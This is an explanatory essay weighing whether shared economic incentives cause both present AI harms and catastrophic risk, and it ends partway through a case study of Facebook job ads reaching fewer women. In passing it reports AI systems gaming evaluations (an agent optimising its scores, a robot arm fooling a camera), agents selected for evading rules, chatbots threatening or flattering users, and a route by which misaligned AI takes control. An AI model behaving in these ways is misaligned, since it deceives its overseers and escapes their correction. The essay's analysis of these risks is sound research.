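# Whether the same economic incentives cause today's AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

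## What is claimed and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who sees a job advertisement, which patients receive extra care and which families a welfare office investigates. Some have discriminated against people, wrongly accused them or manipulated them. *Near-term harm* means damage of this kind that deployed AI systems have already done. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

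Some researchers and critics argue that today's AI harms and catastrophic AI risk have the same cause. Firms, platforms and governments build and deploy AI for money, votes, security or status, and these rewards depend only loosely on whether the public ends up better off. On this view, a company that sells a hiring tool without checking it for bias and a company that trains a dangerous model without adequate precautions are responding to the same *incentive structure*, meaning the rewards and penalties attached to their choices. If so, changing those rewards and penalties should reduce both dangers.

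### The weak form and the strong form

People who make this argument differ over how much changing the incentives would reduce today's harms and catastrophic risk. In the weak form, incentives contribute to both, along with other causes. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) takes this position, since it lists competitive pressure alongside a technical cause. In the strong form, incentives are the main cause of both, so changing them would largely remove both.

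In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) come close to the strong form of the claim. They argue that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, is economic as well as technical, because an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to raise social, environmental and existential risks together. But they say only that post-growth policies, which put wellbeing ahead of GDP, could reduce AI risks substantially, not that they would remove them.

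The weak form of the claim requires only that changing today's incentives, and nothing else, would reduce both near-term harm and catastrophic risk. The strong form requires that the same change would reduce both to small fractions of their current levels. If the change cut both by 5%, that would confirm the weak form and count heavily against the strong one.

Versions of the weak form are easy to find among people who work on AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts can revise their answers after reading one another's comments. One participant called competitive dynamics "a major factor" in chatbots that say whatever keeps a user talking. Another revised their scores after concluding that quite severe scenarios could result from firms cutting corners on safety. These anonymous opinions show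 that some experts hold the view, but they don't establish that it is right.

### How researchers came to be divided

The claim bears on a long-running dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the study of catastrophe, usually called AI safety, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves and could not control it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from earning a high score without doing the job. AI ethics, the study of present harms, grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to attribute problems to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers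 tend to see old inequalities that software has encoded and spread.

Ethics researchers complained that speculation about extinction drew money and attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* reported in August 2022 that many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at the big AI labs as public relations that did not change the direction of AI development. The dispute became far more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, eventually signed by over 30,000 people, that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, recount how other researchers who also work on AI's risks to society attacked the letter for disregarding harms that the industry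 was already causing. In May 2023, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk drew a similar reply. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why anyone should feel confident about handling future risks while the hard work on present ones goes undone. Whether talk of extinction crowds out concern for present harm can be tested empirically, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, concluded that it does not.

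The separation shows up in the research literature. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keywords and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one camp. But the same sorting classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, which suggests the camps are less separate than the first figure implies. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and placed 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also includes papers that simply don't mention the other field, and a paper on noisy data has no obvious reason to discuss racial injustice. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, so most researchers seem to be ignoring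 the dispute.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

The usual names for the two camps, "near-term" and "long-term", add to the confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used each label to mean several things at once. Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Sorting issues into two groups also hides questions that fit neither, such as whether injustice from algorithms already in use could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

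It also leads people to misread one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni rejected Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

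They propose four dimensions instead, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it is with immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the effects are well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether to look at effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

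Human extinction and a wrongful accusation of welfare fraud differ greatly on all four dimensions. An argument that links them must address each difference, and it may succeed on some and fail on others. For example, an incentive to skip testing could plausibly affect the makers of both weak and powerful systems, which would address the difference in capabilities, but it does not follow that the damage would grow until it became extreme.

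In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) expect many present effects of AI, in surveillance, job automation and the military, to become more disruptive as the technology improves. They also argue that present problems can leave a society more vulnerable to later dangers. One harm would then be a cause of the other, which is different from both having the same cause.

Stix and Maas's practical proposal does not require the two camps' problems to have the same cause either. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a particular measure without reconciling their reasons for it. One person may want rules against AI disinformation because of the next election and another because of civilisation's long-run prospects. Stix and Maas concede that these agreements can prove brittle when circumstances change, and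 that a sloppy one may contain only vague principles. Still, if the two camps can back the same policy for unrelated reasons, their agreement on it is weak evidence that their problems have the same cause.

### The terms of the argument

An *externality* is a harm that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it and receive no compensation. For example, a bar may earn money by playing loud music until three in the morning while its neighbours lose sleep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, which have less reason to pay for safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future, the personal downside of risking extinction can be small compared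 with the personal gain.

A *race* is competition in which each actor takes more risk because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that in the early days of commercial aviation, airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep ticket prices competitive. The report draws the parallel with AI cautiously, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

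*Market discipline* is the opposing pressure towards safety, which arises because customers, courts, insurers and investors punish firms for bad products. A restaurant that poisons its guests, for example, faces lawsuits and loses customers. *Market power*, a firm's ability to set terms because its customers or users have few alternatives, weakens that pressure. The only petrol station on a long road can neglect its toilets and still keep its customers. The 2025 edition of the safety report notes that firms in a protected position may take excessive risks, though the evidence is mixed. Both fierce competition and too little competition could therefore make products less safe, and a policy that addresses one problem might worsen the other.

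A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what people want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a school can raise them by drilling pupils on past papers. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the example of an AI agent that spends its computing capacity on passing performance evaluations instead of delivering the software its owner wanted.

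Proxies and misalignment often occur together, but they can have different causes. A company may choose a bad proxy because it is cheap or profitable, and the system then does exactly what the company asked. Or the company may ask in good faith and get something else. In Pinter's economic model, the owner of an AI agent places no value on its proxy score and loses the useful work it should have done, so the owner wants the misalignment to stop. There is still an externality, because the agents' misbehaviour also raises the probability of an economy-wide loss, and no single investor takes account of that effect.

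*Lock-in* is a state of society, good or bad, that the people living in it can no longer reverse. A small-scale example is a community that cannot recover its unrecorded language after the last speakers die, even if it wants to. Stix and Maas discuss the fear of a "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to keep its values in force indefinitely.

### What would show a common cause

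A *common cause* is one factor that contributes to two outcomes, so that changing it would change both. Suppose the people in an office keep coughing and the printer keeps jamming. Damp air could cause both. If someone runs a dehumidifier for a month, changes nothing else, and both problems ease, that is good evidence that damp air was a common cause. A high humidity reading alone would not be enough, because the coughs might come from a cold and the jams from cheap paper.

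Finding a profit motive alongside two AI harms does little to show that the motive caused them. Almost every commercial product comes from a firm that wants to make money, and most of those products don't discriminate against anyone. The harm might also have happened without the motive, since a charity that trained a system on biased records could get the same biased results. The word "incentive" also covers rewards that have little to do with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists companies that oppose some AI regulation for the sake of future profits, states that compete over AI for economic and strategic benefits, and individuals who want to reduce the stigma on romantic relationships with AI. It is hard to think of a single reform that would affect all of them.

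The factor may also operate outside the AI industry. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, whose authors reject the case for existential risk from AI, gives pandemics as an example. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparedness would cost most countries one to two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since 2009, most of which governments never carried out. The essay argues that this is because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness. If that is right, reforming AI companies would leave much of society's neglect of catastrophic risk in place.

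### Four questions for every case

A test of the claim has to name an actor and the reward that actor responded to, such as a platform that earns money from each click or a minister who wants to look tough on fraud. "Capitalism" is too broad. If "incentive" covers every human motive, the strong form of the claim becomes true by definition and of no use to a regulator.

Knowing who bore the harm helps identify its cause. If the victims were paying customers, market discipline could have prevented the harm, and the reason it didn't needs explaining. If they were outsiders, the harm is consistent with an externality. If the organisation itself suffered most, it already had a reason to avoid the harm, so ignorance or technical failure becomes a more likely explanation than a bad incentive.

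The dehumidifier test is whether the harm would have disappeared if the incentive had been different. It bears most directly on the difference between the weak and strong forms of the claim. Good evidence would come from comparing the same organisation before and after a change in what it earns or risks, comparing similar organisations with different rewards, or running an experiment that removes the reward. Without such evidence, the answer is a guess about N′ and deserves low confidence. If the harm shrinks but persists when the incentive changes, that supports only the weak form.

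*Could the same mechanism, with more capable AI, lead to catastrophe?* Nobody can compare C with C′ here, because nobody has observed either. The answer therefore needs an argument for each step from the present harm to the catastrophe. Showing that the harm is repeated is not enough, since a platform can show a biased advertisement a billion times without making extinction more likely. Stix and Maas leave open whether the failures of present systems are small-scale examples of what advanced systems would do. Bristow and colleagues think the whole divide stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. Two readers could therefore agree on everything that happened in a case and still answer this last question differently.

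## Arguments for a common cause and rival explanations

### Two root causes

Brauner and Chan helped write the May 2023 statement on extinction risk and collect signatures for it. They answered the complaint that it distracted people from present harm by arguing that present harm and extinction risk share root causes, and they described two of those causes.

Some argue that today's AI harms and catastrophic AI risk share two causes. The first is the technical problem that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their makers intend. Their example is a health system that meant to allocate care by need but discriminated against Black patients, because its algorithm used past spending as a proxy for need. The second cause is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. Companies often have a strong economic reason to release a system before checking it properly.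 Microsoft, for instance, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

Their route from these causes to extinction has four steps:

1. AI systems overtake people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology, the kind of abilities that let humans control the fate of other species.
2. Competing organisations replace expensive workers with these systems, cut back on testing, and give the systems more freedom to act.
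3. AI systems end up running much of society's production, management and military capacity.
4. Nobody has learned to make them behave as intended, so some pursue goals that conflict with human interests. People lose control and may die out.

Competition drives the second and third steps, and technical ignorance drives the fourth. Extinction by this route requires both, so it makes little sense to ask which is the main cause. If better incentives stopped companies from handing power to systems they couldn't control, this particular catastrophe would not happen, even with the technical problem unsolved. Biased records, however, can produce a discriminatory system even without competition. So if Brauner and Chan are right, changing incentives might do more to prevent extinction than to prevent discrimination.

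Their second cause combines two separate causes, competition and limited accountability. Microsoft had a rival in internet search, but the Dutch tax administration, another of their examples, had no rival when it replaced human judgement with software "in the name of efficiency" and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Limited accountability might explain the Dutch case, but competition can't. The distinction matters because each cause implies a different pattern of harm. If competition is to blame, harm should increase when a rival appears. If limited accountability is to blame, harm should be worst where the victims can't complain, sue or leave, whether or not the organisation has rivals.

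Brauner and Chan compare AI with climate change, where governments must deal with air pollution now and prevent worse weather later. The comparison is useful partly because it shows a limit of their argument, which is that two harms with a common cause can still need separate remedies. Burning less coal reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, but a chimney filter catches only the soot. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, but they offer four remedies, including independent audits, that they expect to help with both.

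### Competition between companies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put more weight on competition. They divide catastrophic risk into malicious use, AI races, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. They think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

They support this with examples from industry. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and put the petrol tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed out a new aircraft with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella announced, "A race starts today." Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace,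 wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

The email is unusually direct evidence of motive. The Pinto and the Boeing crashes are weaker evidence, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked them knowing that disaster had followed. To estimate how much competition matters, a researcher would also have to count the cars and aircraft that companies developed under similar pressure and that killed nobody.

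They also make a better argument, based on natural selection. Social media platforms keep the algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the ones that don't. A platform that refuses to use addictive algorithms loses users to platforms that use them. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants users to be addicted. Similarly, if some businesses used AI agents that never break the law and others used agents that merely avoid getting caught, the second group would have more options. Where detection is unlikely or fines are small, those businesses would earn more and others would copy them. Over time, the most common agents would be the ones that are good at evading rules.

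This argument connects a present harm to a future one more closely than a list of rushed products does, because the same process produces both. It holds only if courts and customers don't reliably notice bad behaviour, since otherwise selection favours the law-abiding agent.

Competition can also increase dangers that have other origins. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company that cuts spending on information security to keep up with its rivals, and whose model then leaks to someone with malicious aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as causes, and treats companies' indifference to known risks as an amplifier of all three. This is a version of the weak form, since making companies less indifferent would reduce these risks but not eliminate them.

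*Expert Assessment* (2025) extends the argument to AI's environmental risks. According to the study, companies that delay a product to assess environmental harm may lose their market position to companies that don't. The study cites 2023 work by Hendrycks and colleagues for this point, so it isn't independent support.

When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears psychological and social costs that aren't part of the cost of developing the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure. It then immediately discusses competition between developers, which risk losing customers if they delay a release for more testing, and between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures when they think other countries won't.

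These are different problems, though the same passage covers them. A monopolist would have just as little financial reason to care about the victims of fake images. The passage belongs to only one of the report's four categories of challenge. Another includes the slowness of government, since major laws take years while AI capabilities improve from month to month. The 2026 edition excludes bias from its scope, so it doesn't address whether discrimination has the same cause.

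### Capitalism and corporate power

In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely blames the economic system as a whole. Owners have for centuries replaced some labour with machines such as the loom, but they have always needed people. Lovely argues that AI companies want to remove this last limit by building a machine that "produces labor itself", which would benefit shareholders at the expense of everyone who works for a living. He points out that OpenAI states this aim fairly openly, defining artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. His 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, had already argued that the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms obscures a more important divide, between those who want AI to be more profitable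 and those who want it to be more humane.

Yet *Obsolete* also gives a reason to doubt that profit explains everything. Lovely writes that the leaders of the effort define themselves by their "faith" in machine intelligence, which suggests a motive other than profit. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a September 2026 review of the book, repeats his observation that Elon Musk has sided with a large trade union against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Musk owns an AI company, so his position is hard to explain by financial interest.

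Some campaigners who want ethics and safety researchers to join forces blame concentrated power rather than economic incentives. They argue that a few companies decide which risks everyone else will run, and nobody can hold them to account. On this view it doesn't matter whether AI is crude or close to superhuman, because the same companies make the decisions and the same public suffers if they are wrong. The worry about power is widely shared, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites both political economists and AI safety researchers who have written about it.

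People who believe in a common cause therefore disagree about what it is, and this affects which remedies they should expect to work. Suppose a court split the largest AI company into five. If competition is the cause, the five new companies would cut more corners than the old one did. If concentrated power is the cause, they would do less harm, because none of them could impose its decisions on so many people. O'Neill and colleagues, who blame the pursuit of growth and propose treating AI as a commons, might expect little change, since all five would still want to grow. Blaming "incentives" in general doesn't settle whether the court should split the company.

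### A technical problem that every builder would face

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone no matter who built it. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system has acquired. Those aims might produce the behavior developers want throughout training but very different behavior once the system is far more capable than people. A conscientious public institute using the same methods would face the same problem as a greedy company.

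Small versions of this failure occur even when nobody profits from them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe researchers who trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. The researchers gained nothing from this, which is good evidence that an AI system can go wrong without bad incentives, although fooling a camera is very different from causing a catastrophe.

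But Yudkowsky and Soares mainly explain why building such a machine would be fatal. They still need to explain why anyone would build it before solving the problem, and incentives are an obvious candidate. They also call for an international halt, which would be pointless if people's choices made no difference. So their argument fits the weak form of the common-cause claim fairly well.

People who emphasise the technical difficulty of controlling AI and people who emphasise incentives disagree largely about how long the necessary research will take. If controllable AI needs three more years of research than competing companies are willing to allow, then competition is the decisive cause of disaster, and easing it would solve the problem. If it needs fifty years, easing competition would only postpone the disaster, and nothing short of a lasting halt would help. Hendrycks and colleagues hold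 both views. They think a race is the most likely cause of catastrophe, but they also call control "an inherent problem with this technology" that requires a greater share of technical effort than the other risks.

If the technical explanation is right about present-day cases, companies, hospitals and government offices will make similar mistakes even though they answer to different people, and many of those mistakes will remain even with better incentives.

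### Ideology, rival states and malice

Ideology may matter more than profit as a motive. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that people in these movements want to build AGI because they expect it to bring about a utopia, and that the attempt produces systems that are too general to test properly and already harm marginalised people. This is also a kind of common-cause theory, with belief as the cause instead of profit, though Gebru and Torres are concerned with present harm and not with forecasts of extinction.

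OpenAI's history gives some support to both belief and money as motives. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, which people who mainly wanted to get rich would be unlikely to do. In 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure to attract capital, which suggests that shared belief alone didn't bring in enough money to pay for the computers. Ideology is much less useful for explaining why a health insurer buys a cheap prediction tool. If Gebru and Torres are right about AI companies, frontier developers and the insurer have different motives, which weakens the case for one cause across all AI harms.

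Governments can take dangerous risks without a profit motive, which is a problem for the view that capitalism is the main cause. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without shareholders, and China's government promotes AI partly for national influence. Hendrycks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a government believes that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, while restraint would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. The government may accept the 10% risk. Its motive is security rather than profit, so the example supports competition over capitalism as the main cause. It also implies that a country could reform its AI companies completely and still take the same risk for military reasons.

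Some people simply want to do harm. In 1995 members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poisonous liquid in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, because they wanted to bring about the end of the world. No change to company law would have altered that aim, and commercial incentives could at most affect how easily such a group gets hold of dangerous AI.

### Whether markets already reward safety

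Companies also have selfish reasons to avoid disasters. One participant in the Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that developers want to prevent an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against them. The participant suggested that developers could form a jointly owned mutual insurance company and use it to police one another. The participant thought the industry needed only "a little bit of coordination", but was less certain about coordination between countries.

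If this is right, incentives may lead companies to tolerate present harms but guard against catastrophe. A platform tolerates a biased job advertisement because it costs the company very little, but takes care to avoid a visible disaster that could ruin the company. We could then infer little about catastrophic risk from present harms.

A company weighs only its own losses, so it can have a great deal to lose and still take a risk that is terrible for everybody else. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company along with everything else. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion, so the early release is profitable. Fear of a backlash also works best as a deterrent against accidents that people survive. Economists have modeled when market pressure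 is enough to make companies careful, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

### What 272 experts thought of competition

The Delphi study is the largest recent attempt to measure how seriously specialists take competition. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked participants from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030, so it included events far less severe than extinction.

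Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. Participants gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They lowered this to 7% with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, one of the largest drops in the study. But when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

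The drop to 7% does not prove that changing incentives would work. The study deliberately kept its description of countermeasures brief, so participants did not all have the same ones in mind. Saeri and colleagues add that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall.

A more basic problem is that the survey defined competitive dynamics as racing by AI developers or "state-like actors" that increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems. This definition combines companies with governments and builds in the assumption that racing makes AI less safe. Respondents who rated the category as severe were therefore not judging whether racing causes harm, let alone whether it causes both discrimination and extinction.

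The percentages may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with countermeasures. To me, this looks more like a habit of assigning a few percentage points to the most severe category than 24 separate forecasts.

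The most useful result for the common-cause argument is that participants rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as mostly moderately to highly vulnerable, but assigned them some of the greatest responsibility for prevention. One would expect this pattern if companies impose harms on outsiders. But these ratings are opinions, and experts who have all read the same arguments about externalities may well describe the world in those terms.

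### Is "incentives" too broad to explain anything?

Companies seek profit both when they make safe toasters and when they release chatbots recklessly, so the profit motive can't explain why one product is safe and the other isn't. Even if the profit motive contributes to the harm, a full explanation also has to identify what differs between the two cases.

In economic language, "incentives" can be defined so broadly that the word also covers the main rival explanation, technical failure. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) endorses earlier work that describes misaligned AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a job to another whose aims differ, as when a homeowner hires a builder who earns more by working slowly. If the AI system counts as the builder, then even a purely technical failure is an incentive problem, and the common-cause claim gains support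 only from a change of label. To keep the claim testable, "incentives" should refer only to the rewards of people and their organisations.

The best reply to the objection is that profit explains little by itself, but whether a company has to pay for the harm it causes explains a lot. If a toaster catches fire, the customer who bought it can sue the manufacturer. A company that makes fake sexual images possible may never hear from the victims or have to compensate them.

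*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, provides some evidence for this reply, although its main purpose is to distinguish two kinds of problem. AI systems that mix up facts or fall for simple tricks have technological problems. Who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether publishers lose revenue are questions about incentives under capitalism. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or a manager could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The essay concludes that society can make independent choices about the technology and the economic system, which challenges the view that all AI problems have a single cause.

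The essay's own examples are not so easy to separate. AI companies have made their systems better at using the web and staying within set limits because they made these problems a priority. Yet major models still flatter users and give confident answers without good grounds. According to the essay, this is because developers choose to train models that please people. If so, companies will fix the faults that drive customers away and leave the ones customers like. An appeal to the profit motive alone would not have produced this prediction.

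The incentive explanation may also be wrong, since flattery might just be harder to fix. One way to test this is to study developers with nothing to sell. The essay praises Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good with licensed data and hydropower, but it gives no figures on whether Apertus flatters users less than commercial models of similar ability. If Apertus flattered users just as much, the technical explanation would be more plausible.

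The common-cause claim can be tested against real cases. If it is right, harm should fall mainly on people who can't take their money or votes elsewhere, and it should last longest where the organisation gains from it or is unlikely to get caught. It would count against the claim if a hospital kept using a biased algorithm for years even though the bias earned it nothing and was cheap to fix, or if a welfare office made the same mistakes as a private company when its officials had nothing to gain from them.

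## Job advertisements that reached fewer women

An employer can pay Facebook to show a job advertisement to adults of both sexes and still reach far more men. This can happen even if the employer, Facebook and all other advertisers don't care who hears about the job. Researchers have found that it can result from the higher price of advertising to women and from Facebook's predictions about who will be interested.

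### How an advertising auction works

When someone opens a page or scrolls through an app, the platform has a space to fill. It holds an automatic auction for that space:

1. The platform finds every advertisement whose advertiser asked to reach people like this user.
2. It works out a bid for each one. Advertisers usually set a budget, or the most they will pay for a click, and let the platform bid for them.
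3. It predicts how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.
4. It combines the bid and the prediction into a score and shows the advertisement with the highest score.

According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Facebook's parent company, Meta, multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of the desired action, then adds a score for the advertisement's quality. If advertisers pay by the click, the bid times the chance of a click is the platform's expected income from showing the advertisement once.

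In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open an app once, and three advertisers bid for the ad space. Their advertisements are equally good, and everyone has a 1% chance of clicking on any of them. An employer bids $0.20 a click and a games company bids $0.15, both for men and women alike. A clothes shop bids $0.30 a click but only for women, and its budget covers 600 showings.

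The employer outbids the games company for all 1,000 men. The shop outbids the employer for 600 of the women, and the employer gets the other 400. So 71% of the people who see the job advertisement are men, although the employer offered the same price for everyone.

The gap can persist even if women are more likely than men to click on the job advertisement. If 1.3% of women would click on it, the employer would pay the platform $2.60 for a thousand showings to women. The shop would still win those showings, because its bid for them is worth $3.

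### A test in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a similar gap on Facebook. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same advertisement in 191 countries. It read "Information about STEM careers", and they asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. The website initially offered at most $0.20 a click, then raised its offer in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

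Facebook showed the job advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with 45% more showings to men than to women.

Lambrecht and Tucker then tried to rule out explanations other than price. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of showings against 0.131%), which suggests that the gap was not due to women being less interested. They also tested whether Facebook's software had learned local prejudices about women's work, and found that the gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not vary significantly with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. This second test is rough, because the equality index covered only 42 of the countries and they grouped countries without a score with the low-scoring ones.

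They also considered whether fewer women were on Facebook to see the advertisement. They rejected this explanation because women use the site more actively and made up 59% of its active users worldwide. However, they also report that women had only 44% of Facebook profiles, the same as their share of showings in the test. Neither worldwide figure settles the question, because the website aimed to stop each country's campaign at about 5,000 viewers, so small countries counted for almost as much as large ones. A better check would compare women's share of the audience in each country with their share of Facebook users there.

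The evidence that women cost more to reach comes from the bids Facebook recommended to advertisers. The average recommended bid was 45 cents, and bids for women were about 5 cents higher on average than bids for men. The difference was larger for women between 25 and 44. Data from an online retailer suggest that this is because women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, which made their clicks worth more to the retailer.

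The STEM website paid almost the same for men's clicks as for women's, about 12 cents. We should expect this under the price explanation if the website lost the expensive auctions. The employer in the invented example also pays $0.20 for every click, because it loses every auction in which the shop bids $0.30 to reach a woman. However, Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions, and they call their evidence on other advertisers' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

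Men also saw the advertisement more often on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, about one in seven showings went to women. But women there clicked less than half as often as men, so lower interest may explain part of that gap.

### Predictions about who will be interested

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested price more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same advertisement on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets, but under 45% at high budgets. This is good evidence that price alone can skew an audience.

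An advertisement's content had a much larger effect. With the same budget and instructions, an advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the pictures.

Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions caused this or Facebook was predicting their interest in advance. They made a set of pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but a computer could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, the audience was 58% male for the hidden pictures with stereotypically masculine subjects and 44% male for those with feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures and choosing an audience to match.

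They then advertised eleven kinds of job to the same people, at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. All these advertisements faced the same rival bidders, so the price of advertising to women can't explain why cashier jobs were shown mostly to women and lumber jobs mostly to men.

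These results also weaken the case that price caused the gap in the STEM test. Facebook's software might have wrongly predicted that women wouldn't be interested in STEM careers. This is possible even though women clicked at a higher rate than men, because the software may have shown the advertisement only to women it rated as unusually likely to click. Ali and colleagues' budget test isolates price, but for a different advertisement. Neither study measures how much of the STEM gap came from price and how much from prediction.

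### The 2022 settlement and the system Meta built

To settle several lawsuits, Facebook first stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code, but it did not change its own delivery system. Rules against targeting can even prevent advertisers from correcting an imbalance in who sees an advertisement. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance the audience themselves by buying separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the advertisement because employers may not exclude either sex.

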